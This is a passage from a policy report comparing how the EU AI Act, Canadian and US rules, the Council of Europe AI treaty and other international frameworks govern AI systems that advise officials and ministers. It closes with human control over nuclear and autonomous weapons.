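| Looks up facts, such as the claimant's age | Exempt if the caseworker reviews them |
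| Summarises the medical reports behind a claim | Exempt if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports |
| Chooses which caseworker gets the claim | Not covered |

The exemption for medical summaries is the least convincing. If caseworkers read the reports properly, the summary saves them little time. If they read only the summary, someone could lose a benefit because a diagnosis is missing, and AI summaries tend to fail by leaving things out. The agency would need to check which is happening.

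In policing, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of reoffending. In courts, it covers systems that help a judge interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case. A tool that drafts a judgment is high-risk, while a keyword search of old cases is not. The classification also depends on who uses the system, since the Commission excludes competition and data protection authorities from the rule on courts, even though they decide cases too.

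### A minister's adviser under the AI Act

The last area in Annex III, "administration of justice and democratic processes", contains only two kinds of use: resolving disputes in court or through bodies such as arbitration panels, and influencing elections or referendums. Advising a minister or legislator isn't one of them, although the heading might suggest it. The European Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive, so a system isn't high-risk just because it affects democracy.

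Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy’s little helper?* argues that it is a mistake to leave tools that help write the laws every judge applies out of the high-risk category, when a tool that helps a judge apply one law to one person is included. The article also suggests that lawmakers' tools affect elections, because lawmakers are always trying to win votes. That argument is unlikely to succeed under the draft guidelines, which require that a system be specifically intended to influence voters and that voters be directly exposed to its output. A chatbot that persuades voters to support a party's policy qualifies, but a memo that helps a member of parliament choose the policy does not.

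The rule on benefits doesn't cover the ranking of three reforms either, because it applies to systems that evaluate whether a "natural person" is eligible. These rules depend on the AI's task, not the user's office. An AI that assessed individual asylum applications would be high-risk even if a minister personally decided the cases, but the same minister could ask a chatbot to redesign the asylum system without triggering any of these duties.

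Article 50 of the Act also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A department would normally do both before publishing a policy paper, and a confidential briefing isn't published.

The Commission could add advice to legislators to Annex III without new legislation, since "democratic processes" is already one of the areas the annex covers. It would have to show that the use is at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already on the list. That is easier to do for a system that can wrongly stop someone's benefit than for one that might slightly bias a thousand briefings. The European Parliament could block the addition within three months, and so could the Council, where member states' governments would be voting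 on a rule about their own advisers.

### Canada's levels and the American memorandum

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in an administrative decision. It therefore covers systems that only give advice, regardless of how often officials follow that advice. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publishes the results.

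| Level | Expected effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | Hard to reverse and continuing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and permanent | A human must make the final decision |

A department's most senior civil servant must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. The most serious choices are therefore made by people who answer to parliament. The arrangement also resembles Green's proposal to match the human role to the decision. However, departments classify their own systems by questionnaire, and Dutch auditors found that such self-classification tempts organisations to choose a low level.

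The directive covers decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a visa refusal. A system that advises the immigration minister on how many visas to issue each year falls outside it.

The United States has no general statute of this kind. Federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It replaced the Biden administration's Memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 and merged its categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one called "high-impact" AI. A companion memorandum replaced the 2024 rules on buying AI.

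Under the 2025 memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, civil rights, safety or access to government services. This applies with or without human oversight. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum kept much of its predecessor's structure but dropped a duty to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable, and several specific duties to look for discrimination.

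"Principal basis" is a looser test than Article 22's "solely", and it resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA. It might also cover some policy advice, because the memorandum isn't limited to decisions about individuals. For example, if the Department of Transportation relaxed a standard for truck brakes mainly because of an analysis by Gemini, that analysis would be a principal basis for an action that affects safety. But the agency decides whether its own use qualifies, and officials could easily describe Gemini as a drafting aid. The memorandum's examples are mostly operational uses, such as medical diagnosis and deciding who gets benefits.

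The American rules are also less durable than a statute. One administration wrote the first memorandum, and the next replaced it about a year later without a vote in Congress. Canada's directive is an executive policy too, but successive governments have kept and revised it.

A July 2025 US executive order applies to AI advice on any subject. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Political slant in models is a real problem, but under the order the executive branch judges whether the models advising it are neutral.

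### Who controls a supplier's model

The company that supplies a government's language model limits what customers may do with it and decides when to replace it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes the rules companies write for their models as a form of public power without public authorisation. It argues that adding appeals and expert boards improves how companies use this power but does not give them a right to it.

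According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the US government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to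 rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's concern also applies to other suppliers and outside defence. Any supplier that can update a model can change the model's advice, and a ministry might not notice. But taking control away from the supplier would give it to the executive rather than to voters. In this case, the company's terms would have limited state surveillance, and the government wanted those limits removed. Even people who approve of Anthropic's conditions have reason to be uneasy that a private company was setting them, since another supplier could use the same leverage to protect its own business.

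Neither ruling settles who should set the conditions. Congress could set them by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. For civilian advisers, legislation could also extend Caputo's rule on notice of model changes so that it covers suppliers, and let parliament's experts test the new version before a ministry relies on it.

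### General policy advice

The European and Canadian rules protect people mainly from decisions about them as individuals, and there are good reasons for this. A claimant who loses a benefit has a clear injury and someone to sue, and may have no other protection. A policy, by contrast, already has to survive debate, amendment and the next election. Courts are also reluctant to examine how a minister made up their mind, and many parliaments guard their control over their own procedures.

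Political checks work less well if nobody knows that an AI was involved. In June 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, submitted a bill written by ChatGPT that protected residents from having to pay for stolen water meters. Unbias the News reports that the council passed it unanimously and that he revealed ChatGPT's role only after it had become law. The bill may well have been good, and his colleagues could read all of it before voting, but they had no reason to ask whether a different prompt would have produced a different remedy.

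When officials use AI for general policy advice, they mostly have guidance instead of enforceable duties. AlgorithmWatch reviewed this guidance in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and at EU level. Britain's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and for officials to check outputs, but assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines require traceable results and let each authority decide which steps can use AI without losing traceability. A Swiss government centre goes a little further, requiring officials to be able at all times to justify any decision based on a chatbot's results.

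An official could follow all of this advice and still receive a slanted answer. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a language model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. It gave 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economics institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. The model treated the foundation's change of position as a reason for doubt, whereas many people would find an argument more persuasive if it had convinced an opponent. Checking the facts in the answer would not reveal the problem. An official would have to ask again with a different source or none, which German guidance encourages by advising people to try several prompts.

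A parliament could close part of the gap by extending the French disclosure rule from individual decisions to legislation. A minister who introduced a bill would have to state whether an AI system had proposed, ranked or drafted any of its main provisions, and keep the prompts and outputs for a committee or the audit office to inspect. Members might learn little from a simple "yes", because so many offices now use these tools. They would learn more if the minister also had to name the options the AI had ranked lower, and they could then ask why those options never reached them.

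## International frameworks that could host rules on AI in government

A parliament that required ministers to disclose the AI advice behind their bills would bind only its own government. But a few companies supply the same models to many governments. A supplier could easily refuse one ministry that wanted full records of its prompts or notice before a model changed, but would find it harder to refuse thirty that had agreed on the same terms. An international standard would also help members of weak parliaments, who could cite a rule their own government had accepted.

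No international agreement deals specifically with AI that advises ministers, but several existing agreements and bodies could host rules on it. The most developed is the *Framework Convention*, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council has 46 member countries, is separate from the EU, and includes the European Court of Human Rights. The other candidates are not treaties. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a forum on AI. UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the OECD have each adopted general principles. The Inter-Parliamentary Union has texts for parliaments, and ministers from Latin America, Spain and Portugal have a charter on AI in public administration.

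| Framework | Is it binding? | Does it cover governments' own use of AI? | Does it reach advice? | Can a standing body add rules? | Who belongs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Yes, once in force, on those that ratify | Yes, apart from defence and, if a state wishes, national security | Yes | Only non-binding recommendations | 20 countries and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified |
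| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | Open to study and discussion, apart from military use | Open to study and discussion | No, though the General Assembly can pass resolutions | All UN members |
| UNESCO recommendation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by revising it | Nearly every country |
| OECD principles | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes, by revising them | 38 mostly rich democracies, the EU and some others |
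| IPU resolution and guidelines | No | Mainly parliaments' use | Yes | Yes, through new resolutions | More than 180 parliaments, but not the US Congress |
| Ibero-American charter | No | Yes, its main subject | Yes | Yes, by revising it | Latin American countries, Spain and Portugal |

Most of these frameworks cover AI that advises governments because they define AI broadly or state principles for any use of it. They are much weaker on enforcement.

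### Which AI systems the Framework Convention covers

The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". This definition covers a system that ranks three benefit reforms for a minister to choose from, because the ranking is a recommendation.

The word "infers" narrows the treaty's definition of AI. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) contrasts AI with simpler software that runs on rules written solely by people. By that reading, the treaty would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging. The report is meant to help readers understand the treaty and is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

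States must apply the treaty to AI used by public authorities and by private companies acting for them. The drafters meant this to cover public bodies of every kind and level, presumably including parliaments and city councils as well as ministries. It also covers a company that runs a chatbot under a government contract. When a minister consults a commercial chatbot from a personal account, the company is probably not acting for the government, but the treaty should still cover the minister's official use of it.

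For other private activity, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl) lists three declarations. Norway will apply the principles directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty offers less protection because it regulates companies only indirectly.

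The treaty applies only to activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government could argue that a confidential briefing has no such potential, because the minister is free to ignore it. Critics could cite the experiments on how people respond to advice as good evidence against this argument, but under the treaty the government makes the first judgement about whether the briefing is covered.

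The treaty does not cover national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does cover ordinary policing, as well as dual-use systems when governments use them for purposes other than security. These exemptions leave out much of the military, intelligence and surveillance use that worries Forethought most.

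### What the treaty would require of an AI adviser

Article 5 is the most relevant to ministers and parliaments. It requires states to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. The Council of Europe suggests in its explanatory report that states might focus on risks to effective oversight of the executive. De Vrieze warns of one such risk, governments using AI to outpace their parliaments. A parliament could therefore cite Article 5 when it asks for its own AI tools or for access to the government's.

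However, the wording is weak because it requires a state to try but not to succeed. The phrase about using AI to undermine institutions also fits deliberate misuse better than a gradual, unplanned shift of influence.

Articles 8 and 9 require transparency and oversight suited to the context, and accountability for harm. The drafters wanted people to be able to trace decisions to specific individuals or organisations. A department that kept no record of the prompt or the model version would struggle to show how its AI produced a ranking. States may weigh disclosure against confidentiality, so these articles wouldn't force a cabinet to publish its briefings. A state could reasonably comply by giving a parliamentary committee or an audit office confidential access to them.

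Article 14 gives individuals more definite help. If a system can significantly affect human rights, the people affected must receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by it. This is broader than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because a decision can be covered even if a caseworker signs it. One example is the fraud score that leads caseworkers to check payslips and suspend 40 of every 100 claims it flags. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score is probably only advice. A state could still hold that it substantially informed the 40 suspensions, since nobody would have opened those files without it. Another state could decide that the suspensions rested on the caseworkers' own check of the payslips. Both would be complying, because the drafters left the meaning of the phrase to each state.

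Article 14 would rarely help with the ranking of benefit reforms, because a choice between three lawful policies affects many people but usually violates nobody's human rights. Anyone who wanted to challenge the minister's use of the AI would have to rely on the general duties.

Article 16, on risk management, requires states to have measures for identifying, monitoring and documenting the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, for testing the systems before first use and after significant changes. The duty to test after changes resembles Caputo's proposal that agencies give notice when a new model version alters their decisions. According to Bergamini's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council of Europe has a detailed but voluntary method for such assessments, called HUDERIA.

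The same article requires each state to assess whether to suspend or ban uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest the treaty comes to reserving some decisions for people. A state could use it to ban software from voting on public boards, or to ban systems whose choices take effect unless a minister objects. But each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and it may decide that none are.

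Under Article 19, states should seek public discussion of important questions about AI, "as appropriate". The drafters give citizen juries and public hearings as examples. A government could hold either before it gave its cabinet an AI adviser, but it would not have to accept the outcome. Article 19 would have allowed Amsterdam to go ahead with Smart Check against its Participation Council's advice.

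### Supervision without a court

Each state must set up or choose at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with enough powers, expertise and money for the job. The explanatory report allows this body to sit inside a government department if it is independent enough of the people it oversees. The body's powers matter as much as its independence, as the Ombudsman's failure to stop Robodebt showed.

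The treaty creates a *Conference of the Parties*, made up of representatives of the states that have joined. Each state must report to it within two years and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty. It might recommend, for example, that a decision counts as substantially informed by AI whenever the official saw an AI ranking before choosing. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the drafters expect states to consider them in good faith.

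The treaty requires states to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It creates no court and no international procedure for individual complaints, and a state can leave with a little over three months' notice. It could still have some effect in court, because the European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, as Stoyanova points out.

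The vagueness was deliberate. Stoyanova traces it to a feasibility study of December 2020, which gave three reasons for a framework treaty: detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The negotiators then weakened the protections further. The final treaty has no counterpart to Article 9 of the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Some of the drafting was done in confidential sessions, so the public can't easily find out which governments asked for weaker wording.

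Stoyanova argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, which is plausible for AI advisers in particular. A general duty to protect the separation of powers can apply to a cabinet's AI system that nobody had imagined in 2024, whereas the AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves it out. But the treaty lets states "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that wants to do nothing can claim that its existing laws are enough, and somebody in that country would have to prove otherwise.

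### Why the treaty is not yet in force

The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified first, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament had approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Overheid.nl's list of ratifications showed no others as of 23 October 2026.

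The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU isn't a member. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, three of them from member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. If the fifth came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October 2026, the date would have been 1 February 2027, so the treaty is not in force in December 2026.

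Signatures have come faster. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories in September 2025. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and North Macedonia followed, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced Albania as the 21st signatory in June 2026. A state that signs shows it intends to join the treaty but isn't bound to carry it out.

The three member states whose ratifications the treaty needs will probably come from a small group. The Council of Europe has 46 members, and the 27 that belong to the EU have not signed separately. Fifteen of the other 19 have signed. They include Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which could be the three, since their ratifications count as much as Britain's or Ukraine's. A treaty brought into force that way would be legally valid but would have little political weight until larger countries joined.

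The EU's ratification may also change little for AI advisers. Stoyanova quotes a decision by the EU's member governments that requires the EU to carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The AI Act doesn't treat an AI system that advises a minister on policy as high-risk. The EU can also act only within the powers its member states have given it, and each country mostly decides for itself how its cabinet takes advice.

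Among the governments that have given AI a formal title, Romania is covered by the EU's ratification of the treaty, and Albania has signed but not ratified it. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates took no part in the negotiations, so they could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every party agreed to invite them. The treaty is therefore least likely to apply where voters have the least control over their government's use of AI.

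### The Parliamentary Assembly's report

The Council of Europe also has a Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments. Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member, presented a report on AI and democracy to the Assembly in early June 2026. The Assembly debated and adopted the accompanying resolution on 24 June. The resolution, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (PACE, 2026), affirms that democratic oversight must continue throughout an AI system's life, and that AI should empower people without replacing them.

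In the resolution, the Assembly urges states to ratify the Framework Convention. It also asks signatories to co-ordinate so that they apply the treaty coherently, a request it added to Bergamini's draft. The addition is sensible because the treaty's key phrases can mean different things in different countries. The Assembly also asks governments to consider regulating AI for national security and defence, which the treaty mostly does not cover.

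Resolutions of the Assembly don't bind governments, and this one has little on AI advisers. Much of it concerns disinformation, deepfakes and social media. It notes that biased data can lead to ill-informed policy and that AI may take on more decisions, but it proposes no specific rule for either. Bergamini lists Albania's Diella among examples of how AI can strengthen democracy, but doesn't ask who would check the system. The Assembly is preparing two other reports, one on parliaments' use of AI and one on human rights in a public sector that relies on AI. A proposal on advisers would fit better in either.

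The resolution's most ambitious request is that all states consider creating a multilateral body solely to oversee AI. The body could define common terms, standards and a regulatory framework, and co-ordinate the work of existing organisations. The Assembly doesn't specify who would vote in it or what powers it would have.

Membership would be the hardest part to settle. If every country belonged, the governments that don't hold free elections would be unlikely to agree that an elected parliament must be able to inspect a cabinet's AI advice. A body limited to democracies could agree on that sooner, but it would overlap with the treaty's own Conference of the Parties. A universal body would have a better chance of agreeing on technical matters, such as a common format for logs or a requirement that suppliers announce model changes, since authoritarian governments also want to know when a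 foreign company has altered the system that advises them.

### The UN, UNESCO and the OECD

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Bergamini recounts. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year without prescribing policies. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and other participants, and its first session is scheduled for July 2026. Both cover only non-military AI.

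Neither body can make rules. The panel could still help by reviewing what researchers know about officials who rely on AI advice. If it showed how little of the evidence concerns ministers who use language models, it might persuade some governments to open their records to researchers.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in November 2021, has the clearest principle on human responsibility. It states that people may choose to rely on AI to get better results, but that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Under the Recommendation, states should always be able to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and AI systems should not have legal personality. Its definition of human oversight includes oversight by the public as well as by individuals.

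Kazakhstan belongs to UNESCO. Its sovereign wealth fund could deny that SKAI's seat on the board conflicts with UNESCO's recommendation, because having a vote is not the same as having legal personality. But if SKAI's vote ever decided a motion, the fund would have to name the person responsible for that vote. Albania's arrangement fits the recommendation better, because Prime Minister Edi Rama is responsible for Diella.

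UNESCO's principle of human responsibility does less to limit an AI adviser's influence. A minister who signs everything the adviser ranks first is still responsible, and the department can report that to UNESCO. Governments report on how they are carrying out the recommendation, but UNESCO can't penalise them. The United States left UNESCO before the organisation adopted the recommendation, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

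The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and last revised them in 2024. They call for human oversight and for ways to override or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. They have already influenced the law, since the Framework Convention takes its definition of AI from the OECD's 2023 revision. If the OECD wrote a good definition of an AI adviser, other organisations might borrow that too.

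The OECD also collects information about what governments do. In 2025 it published a review of 200 government uses of AI, and it already surveys people on how far they trust such uses. It could ask every member whether ministers must keep their AI prompts, who may inspect them and how often officials reject AI advice, and then publish the answers side by side. No government would have to change its law to answer, but one that kept no records would have to say so.

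### Standards for parliaments and civil services

*Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a motion that a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) passed in April, recalls a resolution that the IPU's assembly adopted unanimously in October 2024. The Kuala Lumpur Declaration of November 2025 made 13 recommendations for putting that resolution into practice. By early 2026, more than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI through legislation, special committees, inquiries or public consultations.

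That figure shows parliaments' interest in AI more than their control over it, because holding an inquiry into AI is much easier than obtaining a minister's prompts. The motion acknowledges that many parliaments struggle to keep pace with the technology. It calls on them to give members and staff access to independent expertise, and to take part in international negotiations so that governments don't write all the standards themselves.

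The IPU also published guidelines for AI in parliaments in December 2024, which recommend introducing AI gradually and keeping people in charge of it. They cover parliaments' own tools, so they would apply to an AI that summarises amendments for members but not to one that drafts bills in a ministry. A useful next step would be a standard on what a parliament should ask the government to reveal about the AI it uses.

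Among international frameworks, the 2023 Ibero-American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration has the title closest to this subject. The ministers responsible for public administration in Latin America, Spain and Portugal adopted it through CLAD, a regional organisation. It sets out principles for AI in the civil service, including human autonomy, accountability and traceability. These ministers run the departments that buy and use the systems, so they can put a principle into procurement rules without waiting for a new law. But a rule on AI advisers would also constrain the ministers themselves, and they have less reason than a parliament to insist that outsiders see the advice.

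### Six ways to adopt a rule

Countries could try any of these routes to agree on a common rule, for example that governments must keep the AI advice behind every bill and let a parliamentary committee inspect it.

| Route | Who must agree | Speed | Legal force | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the Framework Convention | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | Slow, and one party can block it | Binding | All parties |
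| Add a protocol to it | The states that want one | Several years | Binding on those that ratify the protocol | Probably few at first |
| Recommendation by the Conference of the Parties | The parties | Impossible until the treaty is in force | Not binding, but states should consider it in good faith | All parties |
| Recommendation by the Committee of Ministers | The Council of Europe's governments | Faster than a treaty | Not binding | 46 countries |
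| UN resolution | A majority in the General Assembly | About a year, if few object | Not binding | 193 countries |
| Standard among parliaments | The IPU's members | About a year | Not binding, but a parliament can write it into its own rules | More than 180 parliaments |

Amending the Framework Convention is the least suitable option, although it looks the simplest. Every party would have to accept the amendment, so with 25 parties, one could hold up a change that the other 24 had accepted. Its drafters also meant the amendment procedure mainly for small technical changes.

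A *protocol* is an agreement that adds specific rules to a treaty. It would bind only the states that ratified it, so a reluctant government could stay out without stopping the others. The treaty's preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues". An early draft, excerpted by Digital Policy Alert, mentioned instruments for specific sectors, and government would be an obvious sector to cover. The drawback is that a protocol could take years. The Council of Europe began to study a treaty on AI in 2019 and opened the result for signature in 2024, but it has not yet taken effect. If a protocol took as long, a rule proposed in 2027 would not bind anyone until after 2034, by which time governments might be using AI very differently.

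The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of all 46 members, can act sooner. It adopted a recommendation on online safety in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026) links to another recommendation, from September, on AI and education. A recommendation on AI advisers could cover countries that never ratify the treaty. It could also contain more detail than a binding text because governments risk less by agreeing to it, though they can ignore it more easily.

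The UN route has the widest reach, and the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI only 11 months after agreeing to create one. A resolution that every government could accept would probably require humans to be responsible for decisions, a principle UNESCO's members have already endorsed, but would be unlikely to require that opposition members see a cabinet's briefings. The United States has also told other UN members that it rejects centralised international control of AI.

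An IPU standard binds nobody, but each parliament controls much of its own procedure and could enforce the standard at home without a treaty or the government's signature. For example, it could refuse to debate a government bill until the minister had stated what part AI played in preparing it. This works only where members are independent enough of the government to pass such a rule. Legislators can also promote one in other forums, including the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, whose 2026 texts include a resolution on co-operation in AI governance.

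These routes can support each other. Parliaments could try a disclosure rule first and learn whether ministers give useful answers or boilerplate. The Committee of Ministers could then recommend the version that worked, and a protocol could follow if enough governments were willing to be bound. But governments might treat the recommendation as sufficient and point to it when anyone asks for a protocol.

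### Should national constitutions settle this instead?

Critics of international rules on AI in government argue, with good reason, that such rules belong in national constitutions. Countries differ on who may make law, how much of a cabinet's work is secret and whether courts can examine it. Bresciani and Palmirani found that even ordinary national laws may not govern a parliament's internal work, so an international rule would intrude further. Governments also negotiate treaties, often in private, as they did for parts of the Framework Convention. A parliament might only be able to accept or reject a finished text that limits its procedures.

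An international rule can set the required result and let each country choose how to achieve it. The explanatory report to the Framework Convention describes states' human rights duties this way, and each party applies the treaty's principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". If a rule said that an elected body must be able to inspect AI advice, one country could use a committee, another an audit office and a third a special commissioner. States have accepted such limits before. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights requires free elections by secret ballot, but countries still choose their own voting systems.

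This reply is convincing for duties such as keeping records and naming a responsible person, which fit almost any constitution. It is weaker for a list of decisions that AI may never take. Whether an official may delegate a power, and to whom, is a basic constitutional question that democracies answer differently even when no AI is involved. France already allows an algorithm alone to decide some individual cases, while Italy's 2025 law limits AI in public administration to a supporting role. A treaty that chose between these rules would overrule a decision that one of the two parliaments made openly.

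A constitution is also a poor safeguard if the government controls the parliament and the courts. An international standard gives the opposition in such a country something to appeal to, and other governments a reason to ask questions. But the flexibility that makes the rule acceptable to established democracies would let that government comply only on paper, for example by giving the right of inspection to a committee it controls. A protocol could reduce this risk by requiring states to let opposition members demand the records themselves. That would intrude on parliamentary procedure, so the states drafting the protocol would have to decide whether protecting the opposition was worth having fewer states join.

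## International agreements on decisions reserved for humans

Governments are wary of treaties that limit what their officials may delegate, but they have tried for years to agree that people must make certain decisions about weapons. These efforts are the nearest precedent for an international rule on AI advisers. Most of the texts use some version of the phrase "human control", which can mean that a person takes the final step, can intervene, or is accountable for the result.

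### Nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to both governments' accounts. They signed no joint document, and neither government explained how it would show that it was maintaining that control.

The statement requires human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who has minutes to decide whether to retaliate relies on sensors, an assessment of whether the attack is real, and a prepared list of options. An AI could supply the assessment and rank the options without contradicting the statement, provided the president gave the order. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise, to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear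 weapons. The word "informing" means that the promise also covers advice. A similar rule for civil government would require people to help prepare a minister's options as well as choose between them.

In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because the system was new, it showed only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Like the child abuse hotline staff who resisted faulty risk scores, Petrov had information besides the system's warning. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence assessment, a human would still have been in control but would have had less reason to doubt it.

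In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control and oversight of such systems. The United States voted against it, although it had affirmed much the same principle with China a year earlier. Governments seem more willing to state this principle themselves than to accept wording from other states.

### Autonomous weapons

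The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 their expert group listed ways to limit weapons that can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, including restrictions on the types of target and on the area and length of the operation. In 2025 the group was working on draft text that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons.

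"Judgement" and "control" can require different things. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. The commander has used judgement, perhaps good judgement, about what is in that square. But if the drone picks a tank and fires while the enemy is jamming its radio link, nobody controls that attack. The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from its defence department's directive. That standard would allow this drone more easily than a rule on control would. The words "context-appropriate" are also open to dispute, since each state would judge what its own context required.

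The convention's 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text during the week.

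| Stage | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
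| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Work on the text of rules for autonomous weapons will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told each other in the corridors. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. In Løvold's account, both countries weakened the text during the week, but Russia made the last objections, to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The delegates did not settle what human control means.

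Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must seek them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Groups of states have done this before, agreeing separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks under the CCW had failed to ban either. The largest military powers stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of a new one.

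### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, and an American official's spoken claims about their talks go further than China's published accounts.

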